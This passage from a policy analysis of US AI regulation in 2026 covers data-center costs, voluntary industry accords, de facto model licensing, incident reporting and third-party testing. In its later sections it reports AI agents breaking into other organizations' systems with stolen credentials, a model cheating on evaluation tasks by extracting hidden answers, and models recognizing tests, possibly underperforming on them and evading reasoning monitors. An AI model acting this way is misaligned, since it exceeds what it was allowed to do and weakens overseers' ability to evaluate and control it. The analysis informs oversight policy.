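A halt would prevent new demand while Congress decided who should pay, but it wouldn't reallocate the costs of data centers already running. It would also cost some towns investment and tax revenue they want. Landsman, who represents Cincinnati, described local governments as "desperate for revenue" after state and federal cuts. Tim Profeta of Duke University told Edwards he wouldn't be surprised by a pause but expected Democrats to look for ways to allow responsible development, as the party's governors in Virginia and New Jersey have done.

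### The companies' pledge and the administration's answer

The administration's main answer is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which technology companies promise to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their data centers need. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that signed it in March 2026. The pledge is voluntary, so households can't sue a company for breaking it and state commissions can't fine the company. It also doesn't cover developers that never signed.

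Landsman has said that "a handshake and a promise from these tech companies is not enough". A Senate Energy Committee fact sheet on Heinrich's bill adds that the promise does not specify how the companies will pay. A company could intend to pay its own way and still disagree with its utility about which grid upgrades it made necessary.

States can make the pledge binding by writing its terms into a utility's rates or into a contract with the data center. Gabe Evans, the Colorado Republican who sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, said his bill "codifies" the pledge, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*. That overstates the bill's effect, because the pledge would still bind nobody in a state that considered the standard and rejected it.

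The White House also argues that more supply is the best protection for households. *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) presents the new law as a way to speed up permits and lower costs. Adding supply is a reasonable answer to high capacity prices, but it depends on new plants arriving before the new demand.

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, says its members already cover their own costs. Its representative Josh Levi complained that Congress had narrowed the Ratepayer Protection Act to "single out the data center industry". His objection has some merit, because a steel mill that needs 100 megawatts can require the same new power lines as a data center. Heinrich's bill largely avoids the problem by applying to large electricity customers in general.

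A large customer can also lower other people's bills by sharing the cost of existing equipment. If a utility's existing grid costs $1 billion a year and a new data center pays 5 percent of that, everyone else saves $50 million a year. The saving disappears if serving the data center adds more than that to shared costs, so this argument is much stronger where the grid has spare capacity.

### The November ballot measures

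Voters in 10 states decided 41 ballot measures on data centers on November 3, 2026. In all but one, they backed a restriction or a ban (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters there banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts in Conneaut, Defiance, Sunbury and the city of Oregon, and approved outright bans in Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua. All seven measures in Illinois went against data-center development, though some were only advisory.

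This is strong evidence of opposition in the places that voted, but those places are not typical. More than two-thirds of the measures were in Ohio and Illinois, and towns are most likely to hold such votes when residents are already worried about a project. An October poll by Bowling Green State University, which is better evidence of opinion across Ohio, found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new data centers.

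The results also don't show that voters would be satisfied if data centers paid for their power. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) cites worries about land use and local control as well as energy bills. A company that paid the full $500 million in the example above would still be building on farmland, and people who object to that may keep voting for bans.

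## The case against new federal mandates

The bills described so far would create new legal duties for companies that build AI or run data centers. The Trump administration and part of the AI industry prefer existing law and voluntary cooperation. Republicans in Congress are divided. Obernolte, Hawley and a few others have sponsored binding rules, but by mid-September their party's leaders had not brought any of the 11 AI bills approved by House committees to a floor vote.

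### The main arguments

Trump's main argument is about China. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he didn't want regulations to put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). If advanced AI brings military and economic power, a law that slows only US companies could let China build the most dangerous systems first, leaving the United States with less control over the danger.

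A delay also matters more when the US lead over China is small. In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the former official Michael Sulmeyer warns that China may be closer than many US policymakers hope to matching Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in computer code.

Statutes also go out of date quickly when a technology changes this fast. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of the tasks AI models can complete would grow about a hundredfold during the two years of the 120th Congress, so a test written into law in January 2027 could be far too easy by the time regulators enforced it. Congress could let an agency set the details, as the FRONTIER Act partly does, but agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. If Congress waived some of those steps, companies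 would have less chance to challenge a bad rule.

Compliance tends to cost small companies more relative to their size. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2 percent of its revenue on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20 percent. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem because its audits apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Over the same period, $20 million a year would add up to at most 6 percent of that spending. The objection is much stronger against the AI LEAD Act, which has no size threshold.

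The administration also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The vice president praised this approach on September 29, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). One practical argument for cooperation is that engineers may tell officials more when the officials can't use the information to fine the company. Another is that a voluntary arrangement can start within weeks.

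Finally, requiring government approval of AI models could give a president too much power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an administration can extract concessions, including limits on speech, from a company that needs White House permission to release a model. Democrats who distrust Trump have reason to take this argument seriously.

### The June executive order

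Trump set up the main voluntary arrangement in his June 2, 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber tasks such as hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

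Officials also had to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". That release could come well before the public one. The order rules out reading this part as authority for mandatory licensing.

The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. According to a comment quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, the only major change was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. The commenter opposed the order but considered it a win for officials worried about safety and a loss for the faction around David Sacks, which favors faster development. The administration's policy is therefore partly a compromise between its own members, and its preference for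 light regulation is less settled than Trump suggests in his speeches.

On August 4, officials presented the finished framework at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not publish it (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

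The administration's voluntary framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers could avoid some delay, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The framework could therefore favor the largest companies too. It also appears to exclude the Chinese open-weight models that most worry policymakers in Washington.

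The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so a company that officials turned down could not appeal to a published standard.

### How Anthropic lost two models for 19 days

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. The department used export controls, which limit foreigners' access to US technology. Anthropic restored the models on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

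The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic" federal ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Export rules can also apply inside the United States, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export. Anthropic could not easily have checked every user's nationality, which is probably why Americans lost access to the models too.

Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations the government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default".

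### Trump's remarks from September to November

In mid-September, Amodei urged the AI industry to pace itself. Trump rejected a slowdown but said that guardrails could be added (Ingham, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*). On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*). He also said that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

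On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that developers of frontier models should have:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use.
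2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves, though the accord says it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

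After the election, Trump sounded more flexible. In a *60 Minutes* interview that Reuters reported on November 9, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", while saying that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

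These remarks are less contradictory than they look. Trump had already accepted the idea of guardrails in September, and he seems comfortable with safeguards that companies adopt themselves or his own officials negotiate. He objects mainly to binding rules, but he has left the boundary vague enough that the remarks are poor evidence of whether he would veto a modest bill.

### Does the government already license AI?

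No US statute requires companies to get a license before they sell AI models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed this requirement without a statute, and that courts would immediately have blocked any attempt.

But a company that knows officials can make it withdraw a model has good reason to seek their approval before releasing it. The Anthropic case alone could have been special treatment of a company that had quarreled with the administration. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 suggested a wider policy, as Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. Lawfare reached a similar conclusion in October. So did the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

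They are probably right about the models that most worry security officials, but two cases don't show that the government controls every major release. The system also lacks the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that normally come with a license. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based". Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that it looked likely to become "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

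If Congress rejects the FRONTIER Act, officials will keep the informal power they used in June, which weakens the case against legislation. The bill's emergency orders would at least come with deadlines and a right to a hearing. People who want the government to have neither power would also need a new statute to stop officials from using export controls this way.

### Would rules let China catch up?

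A rule's effect on the US lead over China depends on whether it delays the release of finished models or slows the work of building new ones. Suppose, for illustration, that US companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones and both are improving at the same speed.

| Rule for US companies | Lead after 1 year | Lead after 2 years | Lead after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
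| Every release waits one month | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| Development is 10 percent slower | 4.8 months | 3.6 months | None |

A month-long waiting period delays each model by a month, but the delays don't add up as long as the company can keep working on its next model. When a rule slows the research itself, the delays do add up, and the damage grows every year. The argument about competition with China is therefore strong against a US-only pause like the one Sanders and Casar want, which would stop much of the work.

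The objection about delay is much weaker against the FRONTIER Act, under which companies could normally release a model without waiting for approval. The administration's framework could cause more delay. It includes a government review of up to 30 days and would reportedly limit employees' access to the model during that time. Developers use their newest models in research, so this could slow the next model as well.

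Trump also told CBS that China has no such restrictions. That is too broad, because the Chinese government can veto which AI products its citizens use and what those products say, as the James Madison Institute points out. Those controls are largely political, so they don't prove that Chinese companies spend as much on safety. But they show that a country can regulate AI heavily and still stay close to the frontier.

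### What evidence is there that rules slow development?

There is little direct evidence on whether mandates slow AI progress. RANE, a risk-intelligence firm, warned in June that limits on releasing and exporting models threatened to slow US innovation and help Chinese competitors, but this was a forecast about the administration's own interventions rather than legislation. California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and models have kept improving quickly. This suggests that light rules don't stop progress, but it doesn't show whether progress would have been faster without them.

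On November 5, after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite, a stock index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 percent. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) attributes this to fears that a Democratic Congress and the states would crack down on AI and data centers.

*Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters article carried by The Straits Times, attributes the fall partly to investors' fear that the election would stall the construction of AI infrastructure. Investors also feared for smaller companies that were already struggling to raise money because of higher interest rates. The slide had started in October. The index ended the day nearly 12 percent below its October 6 record, so given the size of that day's fall, it must already have been about 7 percent below the record that morning.

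The losses were also largest among companies that depend on data-center construction. The chipmakers AMD and Nvidia fell 17 percent and 9 percent. Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell only 2.2 percent, although mandatory testing would affect Google much more directly than AMD. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30 percent of the data-center capacity they expected the United States to add in 2028.

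The fall in share prices is decent evidence that investors expected slower construction, but weak evidence of what they thought about testing or incident reporting. Prices also reflect expected profits, which can fall even when research continues at the same speed.

### What AI companies want

Some in the industry want federal rules. On November 5, the day shares fell, the technology policy coalition Chamber of Progress called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026).

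In its own proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published on June 2, OpenAI argues that the federal government has resources no private company can replicate, such as classified intelligence and secure computing facilities. This argument and the company's complaint about the GPT-5.6 process suggest that OpenAI objects more to unpredictable oversight than to federal oversight itself.

Anthropic still has good reason to want clear rules, even after losing its models for 19 days, and it had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Amodei signed the September accord but called it only "a start", Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Sacks, by contrast, treated it as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility".

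Other companies have been less specific. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg spoke at the signing about several layers of auditing and the need for public confidence (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned". Both statements are compatible with voluntary or mandatory rules. Google's Sundar Pichai and xAI's Elon Musk also signed, but a company that signs a voluntary accord might not accept the same duties in law.

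Companies that support federal standards may also have commercial motives. A national standard could replace differing state laws, which Trump tried to curb with an executive order in December 2025, and it could burden smaller competitors. But all six signatories have endorsed independent outside audits for frontier models, so they can't easily argue that an annual audit would be too expensive. They could still object to letting the government write the standard and impose fines of $1 million a day.

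## Do companies report dangerous incidents on their own?

The White House prefers voluntary cooperation, which depends on AI companies being open about their own failures. Trahan objects that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system", as CFO Dive quotes her. Companies do report some serious incidents without a federal law. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers. It is much harder to tell whether companies report incidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover.

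### The October letter to five companies

In late October 2026, senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, to report "misalignment" and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. In a misalignment incident, an AI system takes actions its designers did not intend. The Democrats also wanted the companies to detail their security practices, according to Claims Journal. Lofgren announced the letter on October 28 and Pallone the next day. According to Pallone's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, the letter came from the Democratic leaders of the House committees with jurisdiction over AI.

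The 48-hour limit applies to incident reports. The announcement's headline gives no starting point, and it matters a great deal whether that is when a model misbehaves or when the company notices. The request is also broad enough to cover an AI agent deleting the wrong file, since its designers did not intend that, and large companies run enough agents for this to happen every day.

None of the five companies had to comply with the letter. Members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing or issue a subpoena, as The Next Web reported when Democrats made similar demands in August. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) says Democrats will gain subpoena power on January 3. Lofgren presented the letter as preparation for legislation, saying that "we must have the best information available" (Targeted News Service).

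Reuters reported no answer from any of the companies when it described the letter on November 6. OpenAI's response to an earlier letter, about the Hugging Face attack, gives a better idea of what lawmakers can get by asking.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an outsider had gained unauthorized access to its systems and that it suspected an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that the agent was its own and that it had been testing the agent internally, according to an August letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and promised to keep sharing what it found.

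Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack first, and OpenAI, the company responsible, followed five days later. That is a short time to trace an attack that METR later found had involved about 700 agents. But because Hugging Face went first, the case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have disclosed the attack if Hugging Face had missed it or kept quiet.

The case is clearer evidence that poor monitoring limits what a company can disclose. According to a separate letter from Rep. Casar's office to House Speaker Mike Johnson, the model reportedly roamed the internet for days undetected. Lawmakers also cited a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests of OpenAI models, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026).

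Anthropic's case has the same weakness. Later in July, the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had breached other organizations' systems during tests. It had found them itself, which is the best evidence from that summer that a company will volunteer bad news. But it had missed them for months, according to the letter to Johnson, and it disclosed them when OpenAI's incident was already a national story. Meta had also announced an incident, according to *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026), from Rep. Casar's office.

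Lawmakers of both parties took the attack seriously but drew different lessons from it. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the House cybersecurity subcommittee, joined its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, in asking OpenAI for a briefing on August 3. They wanted to know why OpenAI had not identified the activity sooner (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). Later that month, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill. In a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Sanders (2026) cited the attack as a reason for a pause.

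In September, ten House members, three of them Republicans, called the incidents "warning shots" and asked House leaders to advance legislation (Rep. Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Requiring companies to report such incidents would suit nearly all of these members, because anyone arguing for containment rules or a pause needs to know how often models escape.

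### What OpenAI told Congress

On August 10, Casar, Doris Matsui of California and 27 other lawmakers asked OpenAI to explain how it monitors agents during tests and to release its logs of the attack. OpenAI replied on August 31. Two days later, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because it did not include the logs, but said it revealed "significant security errors" by OpenAI and in outside software the company relied on. OpenAI had pointed him to a technical presentation it gave at Black Hat, a security conference.

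OpenAI answered a letter it could have ignored and gave its critics embarrassing details. But it chose what to leave out, including the logs that an outsider would need to check its account. It could have had good reasons for withholding them, since raw logs of a successful attack might help criminals or expose Hugging Face's data. Giving the logs to a regulator that kept them confidential would address those concerns.

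Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, suspected that OpenAI had more to disclose. In a September 9 letter to the company, Blumenthal (2026) cited a Time report in which an OpenAI staff member said the attack felt like "a big warning shot" to outsiders but referred to related incidents inside the company. Blumenthal also objected to changes at OpenAI that he said would make similar investigations harder. One staff member's remark, reported secondhand, is weak evidence of how many incidents there were, but it suggests that the public record is incomplete. The groups that signed ARI's September letter to the Senate made the same complaint about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

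### What companies publish without an incident

AI companies also publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and the results of safety tests, including some unflattering ones. OpenAI reported in its November card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of recognizing when it was in a test, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

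System cards are still a poor substitute for incident reports. They mostly cover tests the company planned, and companies publish them when they release a model, which may be months after an accident in the laboratory. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also required frontier developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, so recent cards don't show what companies would publish voluntarily.

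Employees are another source of information, but a company can make it risky for them to talk. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Twenty House Democrats then asked the company to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on its models until there was independent oversight, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Even if OpenAI's account is right, other employees may now hesitate to describe an accident to an outsider.

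### The Axios report on unreleased models

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

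OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Both replies are about what the companies will do next and don't describe what happened in the tests.

The article refers to "many employees" without giving a number, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. It is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the models are or what most staff think. It is better evidence about whether companies disclose incidents themselves, because the public learned of the trouble from a news outlet.

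The employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That might protect the public from misuse, but it would weaken voluntary disclosure, because a company may never publish a system card for a model it doesn't release. The FRONTIER Act's regular reports on risks from internal use would matter most then.

### When it pays to keep quiet

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic both involved outside victims, who could have gone public. When a model deceives its developer or disables a monitor inside the company, there is no outside victim to report it. A company deciding only on financial grounds would compare the cost of disclosing an incident with the cost of being caught hiding it, multiplied by the chance of being caught.

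Suppose public disclosure costs a company $100 million in lost business, and being caught in a cover-up costs it $400 million. The last two rows of the table add a fine of $1 million a day for a year, the FRONTIER Act's maximum for most violations. All the other figures are illustrative.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Chance of exposure | Expected cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside victim, no legal duty | $100 million | 80% | $320 million |
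| No outside victim, no legal duty | $100 million | 5% | $20 million |
| No outside victim, duty to report publicly | $100 million | 5% | $38 million |
| No outside victim, duty to report confidentially | $20 million | 5% | $38 million |

The company reports the attack on an outsider even if no law requires it. It hides the internal incident, even under threat of a fine, if the report would be public and the chance of exposure is 5 percent. That chance would have to rise above 13 percent for the fine to work, which is a good argument for audits and whistleblower protection. Confidential reporting also solves the problem in this example, because the company loses less by disclosing the incident.

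Real companies have other reasons to report incidents or keep them quiet. Many of their employees care about safety, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI and Anthropic were, can get into serious legal trouble by misleading investors. But the sale also gives it a reason to avoid bad headlines. If Congress passes one of the liability bills, voluntary disclosure will become riskier, because an admission could be used as evidence in court.

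Supporters of voluntary reporting can point to aviation. Since 1976, US pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential accounts of their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within 10 days. People are often more candid when reporting a mistake protects them from punishment. But airlines also have a legal duty to report accidents, so the voluntary system adds to a mandatory one. The AI industry does not uniformly oppose a legal duty. OpenAI accepts in its June blueprint that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately decide on accountability mechanisms.

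### Reporting deadlines compared

Two states already have reporting laws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and California enacted SB 53 a few months later. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025.

| Measure | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who gets the report | Status in early December 2026 |
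|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Democrats' letter | 48 hours | Not given in the announcement | Congress | Request from October 2026, not binding |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the company learns enough to reasonably believe there was an incident (72 hours) or discovers it (24 hours) | Commerce Department; a law enforcement agency for the 24-hour report | Introduced July 23, 2026; lapses in January |
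| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the company discovers the incident | State emergency services office; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | When the company determines that an incident occurred | State financial services department | Takes effect in January 2027 |

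Obernolte and Trahan's June draft gave companies 15 days to report an incident, as California does, but they cut the limit to 72 hours in the July bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the two texts.

If OpenAI first had reason on July 16, the day of Hugging Face's announcement, to believe that its agent was responsible, a 48-hour deadline would have expired on July 18, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline on July 19 and California's 15-day deadline on July 31. OpenAI's public statement on July 21 would have come two days too late for the FRONTIER Act, unless the company had already told the Commerce Department privately, and ten days before California's deadline.

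But California might not have required a report. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, so prosecutors could have argued that the incident fit that category. The FRONTIER Act covers loss of control even when nobody is hurt. That difference probably matters more than the gap between the three-day and 15-day reporting deadlines.

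### What a very short deadline gains and costs

Fast reporting is valuable when the danger is still spreading. An AI agent that has escaped can attack new targets within hours, and an early report lets officials warn the people at risk. A short deadline also leaves a company less time to settle on a flattering version of events. These benefits depend on someone acting on the report. A congressional committee has no technical response team, so a 48-hour notice to Congress would do less to stop an attack than the same notice to a cybersecurity agency.

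A short reporting deadline does not make companies detect incidents sooner. If a company takes 90 days to notice an incident and the deadline runs from discovery, its report is due on day 92 under a 48-hour deadline and on day 93 under a 72-hour deadline. Trahan's November change would address this delay much more directly by making companies report incidents they should have known about.

The main drawback of mandatory reporting is false alarms. Suppose a company's monitors flag 1,000 suspicious events a year, of which 10 are real incidents, and the company must report every event it can't rule out in time. If its staff can rule out 80 percent of the false alarms within 48 hours, it will send 208 reports, and fewer than one in 20 will be real. If they can rule out 98 percent within 15 days, it will send about 30, and a third will be real. Officials who receive hundreds of false alarms may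 stop reading reports carefully. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by requiring reports only when there is a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, while the October letter's broad request would make it worse.

Early reports are also incomplete. On July 16, Hugging Face only suspected that an AI agent was behind the break-in, and METR's count of the agents came later. A company that has to explain an incident within two days will guess at the cause, and lawyers may persuade it to write as little as possible in case the guess is wrong.

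Congress could avoid much of this by requiring less information at first. The European Union's main cybersecurity law requires organizations to send a brief early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and normally a final report a month after that. An AI law could similarly require companies to first send a brief notice that a model had escaped, with a later deadline for explaining the cause and providing the logs.

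## Can outside testers judge a model, and who should they answer to?

The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act both depend on outside testers to find dangers before there is an incident to report. Testers can do this only if their tests show how a model will behave once people are using it, and if they can report bad news without losing their contracts or their access to the next model.

### Why models are getting harder to measure

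METR's comparisons of models with skilled humans take more human work as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit for public models at tasks of about 27 hours. If three people attempted each of 100 such tasks, the work would take 8,100 hours, or about four years for one person working full time. Models could reach 160-hour tasks by late August 2027, and the same comparison would then take 24 years.

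Longer tasks also tend to be harder to score. A computer can check whether a program runs, but a person has to judge whether a research plan is good. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Still, newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish. That makes recursive self-improvement harder to regulate, because choosing what to research next is the same kind of work.

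METR's time horizon scores are more reliable as a trend than as a measurement of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's score by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true figure for a model scored at 20 hours might be anywhere from about 9 to 46. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

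A law that applied to every model above a particular score would therefore give companies with models near that score plenty of room to dispute whether they were covered. The trend is still reliable enough for Congress to estimate how often the rules will need updating.

Tests can also overstate what models do in an office. OpenAI reported in November that its models perform worse on tasks its employees assign than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's records of internal use. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times what OpenAI recorded and 41 times what Google recorded. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation rather than the tests. The gap is also less reassuring about hacking than about office work,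 because it is easy to check whether an agent has broken into a server.

### When a model recognizes a test

Models have for some time shown signs of recognizing when they are being tested. Nolan's *'I think you're testing me'* (2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports an increase in such signs for GPT-6.2 Astra, which makes that model's test results harder to trust.

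Suppose a model does something dangerous 10 percent of the time when nothing suggests a test, and never when it recognizes one. If it recognizes nine tests out of ten, 1,000 tests will produce about 10 failures, a rate of 1 percent, but the rate in ordinary use will be 10 percent. Running more tests of the same kind won't correct the underestimate. This can happen even if the model isn't scheming, because good behavior learned in test-like situations may not carry over to others.

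A model that recognizes a test of dangerous abilities could also score below its true ability, and testers would underestimate the danger. Testers can look for this by reading the model's step-by-step reasoning, but that check is weaker for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

A model might also recognize a test and behave as it would have anyway, so these findings don't prove that its good results are false. OpenAI acknowledged the uncertainty in a September change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

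Imperfect tests can still be worth running. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The score was hard to interpret because it depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. The next month, OpenAI agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers for information they needed for a task, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Nobody could have predicted that attack from METR's results, but the behavior was similar. A regulator who had seen the June findings would have had good reason to ask how well OpenAI was containing its agents.

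### What records and internal access would add

For the June evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. That is a lot of access for testing a model, but it doesn't show what the model does in actual use.

Records of internal use would help outside assessors find problems that tests miss. Developers already run their newest models on real projects, where there are fewer clues that a model is being tested. If a model broke a rule in 1 percent of tests and 5 percent of ordinary jobs, an assessor who could see both figures would know that the tests understated the problem. The assessor could also check whether the company's monitors had caught those cases. The FRONTIER Act would have its licensed assessors look at internal use for the largest developers.

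METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a voluntary pilot that examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the risk that these agents might escape their developers' control. METR and other evaluators still have to take some of what companies tell them on trust. In an earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR had to assume that the company answered many questions in good faith, and it did not think its methods would work against a developer trying to game the review. Records also have gaps, as when OpenAI's monitoring was reportedly disconnected during tests.

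### When the developer chooses and pays the evaluator

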